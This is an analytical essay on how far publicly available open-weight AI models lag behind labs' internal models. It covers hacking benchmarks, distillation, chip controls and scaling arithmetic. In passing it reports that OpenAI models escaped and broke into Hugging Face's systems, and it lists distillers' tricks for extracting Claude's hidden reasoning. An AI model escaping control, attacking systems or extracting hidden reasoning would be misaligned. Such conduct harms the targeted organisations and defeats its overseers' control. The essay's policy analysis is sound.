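Outsiders can best judge what unreleased models can do by looking at mathematics, because companies like to publish the results. The ten problems in OpenAI's August announcement had each been open for at least a decade, and OpenAI published proofs that a computer can check. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that by early September, an unreleased research version of Anthropic's Claude had greatly improved on decades-old results about the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

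The largest set of results came on October 6, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. They contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three the next day. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI had given it a single prompt for most of them.

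Astra had been on sale to the public for about a month by then. Mathematicians who paid for the best public model were using an older tool than OpenAI's own researchers, and most had no way of knowing how much older. The manuscripts don't show how large the difference in performance was, because that would require running the public model on the same 4,000 problems with the same computing power.

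OpenAI had good reasons to publish, since solving problems brings prestige and customers, but a group using an unreleased model to trade shares or break into networks would have good reason to keep its results secret. The attack on Hugging Face is an example from hacking, and OpenAI itself took several days to realise that its models were loose on the internet.

### From first internal use to an open-weight equal

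When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model had outscored Claude Fable 5.1 on a general index, but nobody had shown that it could match Mythos 5, the partners' model, at hacking. On December 8 the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) supplied that evidence. The two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security, and K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level. It is now possible to follow one ability, hacking, from the first users inside Anthropic to a model that anyone can download:

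| Date in 2026 | Who could use a model of this kind | Days since internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff, with an early version of Mythos Preview | 0 |
| April 7 | Selected partners, with a stronger version | 42 |
| June 9 | Vetted partners, with Mythos 5; the public, with hacking blocked | 105 |
| August 28 | Anyone with enough hardware, using the less reliable GLM-5.3 | 185 |
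| November 4 | Anyone with enough hardware, using Kimi K3.1 Pro | 253 |

The total for hacking is 253 days, the same as for general ability and about twice Epoch AI's average open-weight lag of four months. The usual method would count from Mythos 5 on June 9, giving 148 days, which is within the institute's normal range of four to seven months. Most of the difference from Epoch AI's average therefore comes from the 105 days before June 9, when Anthropic had a model of this kind, at first alone and then with its partners.

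The total could reasonably be shorter. The February version was weaker than the April one, and counting from April 7 gives 211 days. An open model, with GLM-5.3 the obvious candidate, may also have equalled Mythos Preview before November, because K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, which is slightly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Six to eight months is a fair range for this case.

The wait was shorter for Astra in some respects. Willison reports that K3.1 Pro scores 55 on the Artificial Analysis index and Astra scores 53. K3.1 Pro's weights came out 95 days after OpenAI's August 1 announcement and 62 days after Astra's release. For general ability, then, the whole wait was a little over three months, plus however long OpenAI had been using Astra before August.

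By December 8, at least 129 days after internal use of Astra began, no open model had matched it at hacking. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete the institute's hardest network. A week earlier, the institute had said its hardest network was Zero Energy, which Astra had solved.

### Protection from misuse and exclusive use

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because the skills that help defenders find and test flaws would also help attackers if the model were public. Epoch AI reviewed the evidence and similarly concluded that if such models were widely available, software makers would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks. On this reading, the delay gives defenders a head start. Glasswing's partners had Mythos Preview for 143 days before criminals could download GLM-5.3.

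Mark Zuckerberg, writing in the Wall Street Journal, called it dangerous to believe that "the only safe path is an extreme concentration of power". Zuckerberg runs Meta, which competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, but some details support his objection. The known Glasswing members include several of the world's richest companies and a spy agency. Small firms and most foreign governments had to rely on those members to fix the software they all use. There is also a commercial explanation. BBC reporters quoted by The Week see the mix of fear and excitement around AI as a hallmark of the industry's marketing.

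Besides hacking and biology, Fable 5's filters block work on building frontier AI models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train a model across many computers. Anthropic says it doesn't want to speed up developers with weaker safeguards, but the restriction also directly protects its lead, because its staff can use the underlying model for this work and the public can't. How much this access helps Anthropic is uncertain. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not doubled the pace of AI progress, but held that view with less confidence than for any earlier model.

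Both readings can be true of the same decision because they concern different dangers. Withholding a model makes it harder for strangers to misuse it, but doesn't stop misuse by the people who already have it, and it lengthens the time during which nobody outside has anything as good. Safeguards don't prevent misuse by insiders either. During development, Anthropic has a "helpful only" version of its models with no safeguards, which it needs for testing what they can do.

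The law does little to fill that gap. Kwon and Casper (2026) compared AI regulations that governments had passed or proposed in 2025. Some covered only models released to outsiders, while others exempted research and development without clearly separating it from ordinary internal use. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally and argue that the rules did not yet apply. In July 2026 two members of the US Congress introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the government suspend even the internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

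## Why followers catch up, and what could stop them

Whether the public keeps getting similar AI within months depends on why followers catch up. Nobody can withdraw a research paper that the whole field has read, but a company can make its models harder to copy, and a government can ban people from downloading a model.

### The falling price of a given level of performance

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI study of the lowest price at which AI could reach a given score on five benchmarks, covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question.

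Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given score fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year. They collected old price lists from the Internet Archive and estimated the yearly fall by fitting an equation that relates the logarithm of a model's price to its score and the date. The estimate is firmest for science and mathematics questions. For software engineering they had only 19 models, too few to establish that the price fell at all.

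At these rates, a task that costs $100 today would cost:

| Yearly fall in price | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, low end) | $20 | $4 |
| 10-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, high end) | $10 | $1 |
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye) | $7.69 | $0.59 |

Over four months, about the average open-weight lag, the price would fall to somewhere between $43 and $58.

Prices fall fastest for new abilities, so a constant rate is a simplification. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If AI has only just become able to do the $100 task, and the rate slows steadily between those two figures, the task would cost about $2.70 after one year and 29 cents after two. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern: prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring models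 and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. At 1.7-fold a year, the $100 task would still cost $35 after two years.

Both studies measured the price of answering benchmark questions. Finished work also needs someone to check it, and checking may not get cheaper as quickly. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr says that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors may be paying for part of the fall in prices.

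Even when prices are low, customers still depend on the seller. OpenAI runs GPT-5.6 Luna on its own computers and can refuse any customer. The newest AI also stays expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running models on a full benchmark had stayed flat or risen, because the best models are larger and reason for longer. For some models, running one software benchmark cost thousands of dollars.

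### Chips, algorithms and shared ideas

Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the fall. According to Epoch AI, the computing used to train a frontier language model has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, while the cost has grown 3.5-fold a year. A dollar therefore buys about 1.4 times as much computing each year as the year before.

Better algorithms, meaning technical improvements other than chips, lower the cost of a given result more than cheaper chips do. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the effect of algorithms from the prices of open-weight models. Any company can run such a model and sell access to it, so competition keeps the price close to the cost of the computing. A fall in that price therefore reflects better technology more than shrinking profits. Dividing out the fall in chip prices left about a 3-fold improvement a year. Together, chips and algorithms cut the cost of a given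 result by a factor of a little over four each year.

The saving over a few months is modest. Repeating a result four months later would cost about 62% of what it first cost. A follower also has to match only an older model, which cost less to train. If the leader's training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, its model from four months ago cost about 66% as much as its newest one. Together, these mean that a follower who stays four months behind would still have to spend about 40% of what the leader spends on its newest model. This estimate assumes that training gets cheaper as fast as running a model does.

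Makers of open models seem to stay close behind the leaders with far fewer resources. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, writes that the top three American companies have "vastly more resources" and that many people expected their lead to grow. But Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, sees a steady gap of about six months. One possible reason is that ability rises only slowly with computing power. Another is that followers learn directly from the leaders.

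Much of what followers learn from leaders is public. Cloutier and colleagues recount that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on letting a model compute for longer before it answers. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first leading model of this kind, that September, and DeepSeek followed with R1 within months. Other knowledge spreads informally. According to Lambert, people in Silicon Valley discuss their models' latest technical secrets after work with friends at other companies. Chinese companies share ideas more deliberately and build on one another's models.

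American companies build on those models too. The coding company Anysphere based its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Anyone who starts from published weights avoids the cost of training a model from scratch.

Followers also run fewer failed experiments. The first developer to try a method has to work through the ideas that fail, without knowing whether any will succeed. Once o1-preview was on sale, its rivals knew that long reasoning worked and roughly how much it helped. Later models have often needed far fewer resources to reach a similar result, though it is hard to separate this saving from general progress. In 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B came close to GPT-4o with less than a fifth as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's best open model at the time.

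Sometimes followers catch up more easily because the leader's new models are barely more capable than its old ones. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, with little gain in ability. DeepSeek V3 had matched GPT-4o by December 2024.

### Distillation and theft

Distillation lets a follower learn from the leader's model by asking it a huge number of questions and training on the replies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic considers distillation a normal way for companies to make cheaper versions of their own models, but objects to rivals secretly distilling Claude in violation of the company's terms.

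Distillers most want the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. 许 (Xu, 2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that Anthropic ran a test by distilling its own model, Claude Opus 4.8. A model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on a coding benchmark, and one trained only on summaries of it scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore lowers the distilled model's score by several points, but the summaries are still useful to distillers.

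Anthropic strengthened its defences in the late summer and autumn of 2026. It stopped new accounts from editing conversation records, which distillers had done to try repeatedly to extract hidden reasoning. It also added filters for tricks such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language, and resumed charging for requests that the filters block. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that harvested data fell by 90 to 99%. A cut of that size would have reduced the three companies' 16 million exchanges to between 160,000 and 1.6 million. Anthropic warns that distillers can also turn to other companies' models.

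Kimi K3.1 Pro is a first, imperfect test of how much followers depend on distillation. Chinese developers were quiet for two months after Kimi K3, and some observers concluded that Anthropic's defences against distillation had removed their means of catching up. Then K3.1 Pro cut the gap between the best open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis index from 12 points to 3. The Chinese commentator 佘 (She Zongming, 2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, calls this the plainest counterexample to the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, had credited K3's gains to its own changes to the model's design.

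But Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro partly on data gathered before the new defences, or on the outputs of other companies' models. Lambert thinks constant distillation probably explains much of the catch-up so far, but expects it to matter less in future. Developers increasingly train models by letting them practise tasks and rewarding success, which a follower can do without a stronger model's outputs.

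Distillation also can't begin until the follower has access to the model, so it may shorten the wait after a release but not the months when only the developer's staff have the model.

Stealing the weights would remove that wait and give the thief the whole model, even if its developer never meant to release it. The public would gain only if the thief published it, and a spy agency or criminal gang would have good reason not to. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused China of stealing from American labs on an "industrial scale", but AsiaOne linked the charge to distillation. Such accusations don't show that anyone has taken a frontier model's weights, so it is unknown how much theft has helped followers catch up.

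### Budgets and chip controls

A widening gap in spending could lengthen the lag even if ideas keep spreading. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Some of that money goes to serving customers, but to keep pace in training, a follower has to increase its own budget about as fast.

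The earlier arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how far behind a follower would be if it couldn't copy the leader and had to work alone. A follower with 40% of the leader's budget would be four months behind, and one with a tenth would be about ten months behind. Each time the follower's share halves, the lag grows by about three months. Copying shortens these lags.

The money depends on customers, which is why Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-run gap as mainly an economic question. Customers also supply data, and the article expects that closed companies could pull ahead by training continuously on user feedback. A developer doesn't get this feedback from people who run its model on their own machines.

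The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, which limits how much computing Chinese developers can get for their money. Smugglers evade some of these controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that they moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, which is less than a third of what Anthropic spent on computing in one quarter. China is also 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, though China has reportedly begun large-scale production of one kind of chipmaking machine.

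Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite the controls. They might have been closer without the controls, and the controls could slow them more if the computing needed to train a frontier model keeps rising fivefold a year.

### Open models without dangerous skills

Developers of open models can also leave out a skill, for example by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. This should protect better than training a model to refuse, because users can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing, whereas they would have to teach it a missing skill.

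Some open models rarely refuse harmful requests in the first place. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

If the makers of open models left out hacking ability in this way, their models could stay a few months behind the best AI in general but fall much further behind in hacking. Criminals would lose a tool, and so would anyone trying to defend themselves against a government or company with an unrestricted model.

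### The 2026 dispute over open weights

Kimi K3's release in July 2026 set off a political fight in Washington over open weights. The White House was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. On July 24 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which more than 50 companies had signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the letter's case is that open models widen access, help the economy and make AI providers compete. Several signatories use Chinese models.

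The letter recommends cheap, specialised open models for most work and "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems". It doesn't ask for every model to be open. This arrangement would help businesses bargain with their suppliers, but it wouldn't give the public anything equal to the best AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic both warned policymakers about powerful open models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei objects that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights. OpenAI, which publishes its own open model, complained mainly about distillation. Its spokesperson said that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework to test new models. Both companies would benefit if the government restricted their cheaper competitors. David Sacks warned of regulatory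 capture, where large companies could use safety rules to keep smaller ones out.

The best reason to allow open weights, for anyone worried about concentrated power, is that nobody can switch them off. In June the US government cut the public off from Fable 5 with a single order to one company. More directly, open weights helped Hugging Face defend itself when OpenAI's escaped models, one of them unreleased, broke into its systems. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an older model that anyone could download.

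SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks people overrate this kind of defence, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is too fast for a hospital to match.

Opponents of open weights argue that releasing them can also concentrate power. A developer that runs its own model can refuse to help an army officer plan a coup, or can close the officer's account, but it can't do either once the officer has the weights. Anthropic also warns that foreign labs can pass abilities distilled from other models to military, intelligence and surveillance services. A government that already controls its police and army may get more out of a good open model than its citizens do.

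This argument is strongest for plotters and governments that have no frontier AI of their own. It is much weaker for the leaders of AI companies and the governments that can command them, because they would still have the best closed models if open ones were banned. A ban would also take away some of the tools that others could use against them. And it couldn't stop a foreign army from using weights it had already downloaded.

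Özcan and colleagues propose a compromise in which developers publish a model's weights only after showing that they can keep its risks low. Developers could then release most models but would have to withhold those with the most dangerous abilities, which may matter most in a struggle for power.

### No ban so far

As of November 20, 2026, the US government had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company for its models, according to AsiaOne. An official panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. Listing an AI lab would effectively stop Americans from using its technology without a licence, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026).

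Officials looked at milder measures instead, including security warnings and limits on government purchases. In mid-October the federal government still had no general policy on distillation (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*), though two senators had introduced a bill against it. In November the administration was considering a rule requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models.

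A ban would be costly for American businesses. In October the three most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the food delivery company DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi. Even a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

### Dependence on a few publishers

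Public access to near-frontier AI now depends largely on a few companies, most of them Chinese, that choose to publish their models' weights and could stop doing so. Lambert recalls that the leading open models used to be almost always Meta's Llamas. Meta still publishes a model called Muse Glimmer but keeps Muse Spark closed. Moonshot at first sold K3.1 Pro only as a service, and could have kept doing so.

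The Chinese government could also stop Chinese developers from releasing open weights if it came to see their best models as too dangerous or too useful to give away. So far, Xi Jinping has supported open weights while stressing "human control" over AI, and China's current rules deal more with political content than with hacking or biological weapons.

American developers' models could partly replace the Chinese ones. By Raschka's count, the public's lag in early December would have been nearly three months longer without the Chinese models. The difference might have been even larger, because some American developers build on Chinese weights. If Chinese releases stopped, people could keep running the models they had already downloaded, but they would have to wait for an American company to publish something better.

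## How much capability a few months represent

The capability gap between the leaders' AI and the public's is roughly the public's lag multiplied by the rate of AI progress. If progress speeds up, the same four-month lag means a bigger gap.

Epoch AI found that the top score on its capabilities index, the ECI, rose by 6 points a year until September 2024, when the first reasoning model came out, and has risen by 14 points a year since. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. A four-month lag used to amount to 2 points and now amounts to nearly 5.

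Kimi K3 fits the rule well. It scored 157.3 when it came out in July 2026, about 4.4 months after the first closed model to score that high. At 14 points a year, 4.4 months is worth just over 5 points, and the best closed model was just over 5 points ahead. The averages fit less well. Epoch AI's average lag was four months, but the average gap was 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the current rate. Epoch AI's lenient criterion for when an open model has caught up probably explains most of the difference, since the stricter criterion gave a lag of six months, worth 7 points.

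### Converting months into task length

Task length is easier to picture than index points. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. Horizons have grown exponentially. If they double every D months, a leader L months ahead has a horizon 2^(L/D) times as long as the follower's.

For example, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models lag by 4.4 months on METR's tasks. If horizons double every 5.5 months, the leader's horizon is about 1.7 times as long as the follower's. If they double every 3.9 months, it is about 2.2 times as long, so when the leader's model can complete 20-hour tasks half the time, the follower's can complete tasks of about nine hours half the time.

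The doubling time is uncertain. METR's original estimate was seven months, which means roughly threefold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts it at about 3.5 months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The table covers this range. Its last column uses the 253 days between Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of an open-weight model of that kind.

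| Doubling time of horizons | 3-month lag | 4.4-month lag | 8.3-month lag (253 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 5.5 months | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 3.9 months | 1.7 times | 2.2 times | 4.4 times |
| 3.5 months | 1.8 times | 2.4 times | 5.2 times |

A horizon half as long doesn't make a model half as useful. METR fits a curve that relates the length of a task to a model's chance of completing it. On that curve, the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are a fifth as long as those it completes 50% of the time. From this it is possible to work out how a follower with a horizon 2.2 times shorter would do on the same tasks as the leader:

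- On a task that the leader completes 50% of the time, the follower succeeds about 34% of the time.
- On a task that the leader completes 80% of the time, the follower succeeds about 67% of the time.
- On a task one hundredth as long as the leader's horizon, the leader succeeds 98% of the time and the follower 96%.

Someone who uses AI for short jobs would hardly notice the lag, but on long projects that the AI has to finish by itself, the leader's model would succeed about 1.5 times as often as the follower's.

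### Training budgets and diminishing returns

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the capability gap will eventually shrink, even if leaders keep spending more on training than everyone else. They compare a leading developer, whose training budget grows every year, with a follower who can never spend more than $1,000 to train a model.

They measure the difference in loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower is better. Loss falls in a regular way as the computation used in training, C, increases:

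loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of computation can bring the loss below 1.7. Each doubling of computation removes about 10% of the loss above 1.7, so each further improvement takes more computation than the last.

Both developers benefit from cheaper chips, which give 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make that computation 2.8 times as effective. Together these multiply the follower's effective computation by 3.92 a year. The leader also increases spending 3.57-fold a year, so its effective computation grows 14-fold. The loss gap after t years is the follower's loss minus the leader's:

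gap = 1070 × (3.92^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − 1070 × (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)

C₀ is the computation that $1,000 buys at the start, about 10^20 operations. The formula gives these values:

| Years from start | Leader's budget | Follower's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 2 | $13,000 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
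| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | Over $100 trillion | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The leader's loss falls faster at first, so the gap widens. The gap peaks after about 3.3 years, then shrinks because the leader has little loss left to remove while the follower's loss is still falling. The timing of the peak depends on the growth rates and on the exponent of 0.155, but not on the size of the starting budget. With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, the gap peaks after nine or ten years.

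The last row of the table is a mathematical exercise, since no company could spend roughly the world's yearly output on one model. The conclusion doesn't depend on that row, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap hardly changes if the leader's budget stops growing after five years.

In this model, the follower falls further behind in time even as the gap in loss shrinks. It always takes 1.93 times as long as the leader to reach a given loss, so after ten years it has reached the leader's level from year 5.2 and is 4.8 years behind. The lag can grow while the gap shrinks when progress on the chosen measure is slowing down.

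Real makers of open models are much stronger than the $1,000 follower because they raise their budgets, copy leaders' methods and train on leaders' outputs. If the $1,000 follower nearly catches up, well-funded makers should too, provided loss is a good measure of what matters.

According to the paper, tiny differences in average loss can hide large differences in ability. For example, only a small share of text involves arithmetic, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict it. The paper also models tasks that require several correct steps in a row, and finds that the leader's advantage lasts longer as the number of steps grows. Its comparison of real models of different sizes was inconclusive, though the gap seemed to be steady or growing.

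They call the years when the gap is large a "governance window", when regulators have only a few powerful developers to watch. But they warn that small groups could gather power and influence during that window.

### Why the choice of measure matters

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same authors, shows how much the conclusion depends on the measure of performance. It again compares a leader and a follower whose effective computation grows exponentially at different rates, and examines whether the difference between them on a given measure shrinks to zero in the long run.

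If a measure of capability has a maximum, the leader's advantage on it eventually shrinks, because the leader nears the maximum first while the follower keeps improving. One such measure is how often a computer beats people at chess. In 1997 a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and now any cheap smartphone could do the same. A supercomputer would play better chess than the phone, but it could not beat human champions much more often.

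If the measure has no maximum, followers converge only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of computation. Squaring the computation, from 10^20 operations to 10^40, adds only 0.69 to log log C.

The function log log C is the dividing line because it keeps the gap constant when two developers' computation grows exponentially at different rates. Suppose the leader's computation grows as b^t and the follower's as a^t. The logarithms of these are t × log b and t × log a, and their ratio is always log b / log a. Taking the logarithm again turns this fixed ratio into a fixed difference, which would be about 0.66 with the growth rates above. On a measure that grows faster than log log C, the gap never closes.

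Time horizon, for example, has no known maximum and grows much faster than this. It is closely related to accuracy per step, which cannot exceed 100%. Suppose a task consists of many steps and a model fails if it gets any step wrong. A model with a 0.2% chance of error at each step can complete about 346 steps half the time. With a 0.1% chance of error, it can complete about 693. The error rates differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, and the gap will shrink as both models improve, but the better model can still complete tasks twice as long.

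Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with a follower whose spending has been fixed since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. They extend METR's original trend, in which horizons double every seven months, and assume the follower moves along it at 55% of the leader's speed. Calculated from their published constants, the gap in success rates on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points in autumn 2026, and the gap on four-hour tasks peaks at about 47 points in early 2028. By 2040 both models would complete almost every one-hour task, but the leader could take on work that would take a person thousands of years, while the follower could only take on work of about eight months. Fogelson and colleagues call these results stylised estimates, not forecasts.

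The step-by-step picture also shows a weakness in applying either paper to the present. Under this picture, halving the error rate, and so doubling the horizon, takes about 90 times as much training computation. A leader whose effective computation grows 14-fold a year would need about 20 months to do that, but horizons have been doubling every few months. Something other than larger training runs on text must be producing most of the recent gains. The most likely source is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

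Both papers also assume that improvements in algorithms reach everyone. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that a leading company may keep some of its discoveries secret. As long as some progress spreads, followers would still converge with the leader in the long run on measures with a maximum, but more slowly. Eventual convergence would offer little protection against a group that might use its lead within months.

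### Contests in which only relative strength counts

Followers' win rates converge with leaders' against an opponent whose strength stays the same, such as a human chess champion, because a win rate can't exceed 100%. But when a follower competes against a leader who keeps improving, the follower's chance of winning depends on both sides' strength.

Researchers who study games give each player a strength score. A player's chance of winning is their score divided by the sum of both scores, so a player with twice the opponent's strength wins two games in three. In several board games, strength rises as a power of training computation, with no sign of a limit until play is close to perfect. If the leader's computation keeps growing faster than the follower's, the follower's chance of beating the leader falls towards zero, even as both get better at beating people.

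If the follower stays a constant number of months behind and strength grows exponentially at a steady rate, the leader's odds of winning stay the same over time. Suppose that strength in some contest grew in line with time horizons, which nobody has shown. A leader with 2.2 times the follower's strength would then win about 69% of single games and about 91% of best-of-eleven matches. The follower would have a reasonable chance in any one game but would usually lose a long series.

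Sometimes only first place counts. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to whichever model performs best. If luck plays no part, the leader wins every time, however small its advantage.

Whether a few months matter to someone resisting domination therefore depends on what they need AI to do. Translating a banned book is a fixed task, so once public models do it well, it doesn't matter if someone else has a better one. Telling real videos from forged ones is a contest, because the forgers' AI is improving too. Most of what people fear from a small group, such as breaking into defended networks or outmanoeuvring opponents, is closer to a contest. Benchmarks with a maximum score will understate the leader's advantage in these contests.

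Contests can also have a ceiling on performance. In simple board games, players with different computing budgets become equally strong as they approach perfect play. Nobody knows whether hacking or politics has such a ceiling, or how far today's models are from it. A group's relative power also depends on its money, soldiers and legal authority, as well as the relative strength of its model.

### The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

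All the conversions so far assume that progress continues at its recent rate. In November 2026 OpenAI released data suggesting that one part of that progress had become much faster. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which is its models' loss after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use this measure for shared safety limits.

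*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) uses data on 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested each model on code from its own systems that it had kept out of training. The paper fits one straight line to the models from 2022 to early 2026 and another to those after February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year on the first line and 0.156 a year on the second, which is 7.1 times as fast.

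By this measure, three months of progress at the new rate equal 21 months at the old rate. The average open-weight lag of four months would equal more than two years at the old rate.

But loss falling seven times as fast doesn't mean that capability is growing seven times as fast. Pretraining loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent gain in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that 22-point difference is about 19 months of progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes a similar point about GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart but differ little in loss. They are 27 points apart on Epoch AI's index.

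Tests of capability show a smaller and earlier speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration, beginning in 2024, on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ECI and another capability index, the MCI, don't show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers.

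The loss figures may also be unreliable. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and it may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into pieces, which affects the score. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a product of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

If the drop is real, it may be a one-off. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of saved-up research at once in a new model. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described the model in similar terms. If so, part of the drop was OpenAI catching up to where it would otherwise have been, and there is no reason to expect the same rate to continue.

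The data still matter. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Reinforcement learning could then turn a lower loss into a larger advantage, which outsiders would not see until the company released the finished model.

### AI that does AI research

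AI could accelerate progress much more by helping to build its own successors. Developers already use AI to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods. If this makes research faster, the next model arrives sooner and helps with research even more. A developer that was three months ahead of its rivals when this cycle began could use those months to do research that would previously have taken years.

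The rule from the start of the section shows what that would mean. The table gives the value of a three-month lead if the leader's progress speeds up, taking 14 ECI points a year and a 3.9-month doubling time as the normal rate:

| Leader's speed compared with normal | Normal progress in a three-month lead | ECI points | Ratio of time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 months | 3.5 | 1.7 |
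| Twice as fast | 6 months | 7 | 2.9 |
| Four times as fast | 1 year | 14 | 8.4 |
| Twelve times as fast | 3 years | 42 | 600 |

The last row is a bigger gap than the 36 points between GPT-4, from March 2023, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026.

The lag would also grow if the leader sped up and followers didn't. A leader working at four times the normal speed would do in three months what a follower at normal speed would need a year to repeat, and the leader would pull further ahead during that year. The premise that the public gets similar AI within months would then be false, even if nobody had banned or hidden anything.

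Followers might also speed up by using released models for research, but later than the leader, which has each new model first. The version they get may also be weaker. For example, the public version of Fable 5 refuses to help build frontier models.

#### Signs of a speed-up so far

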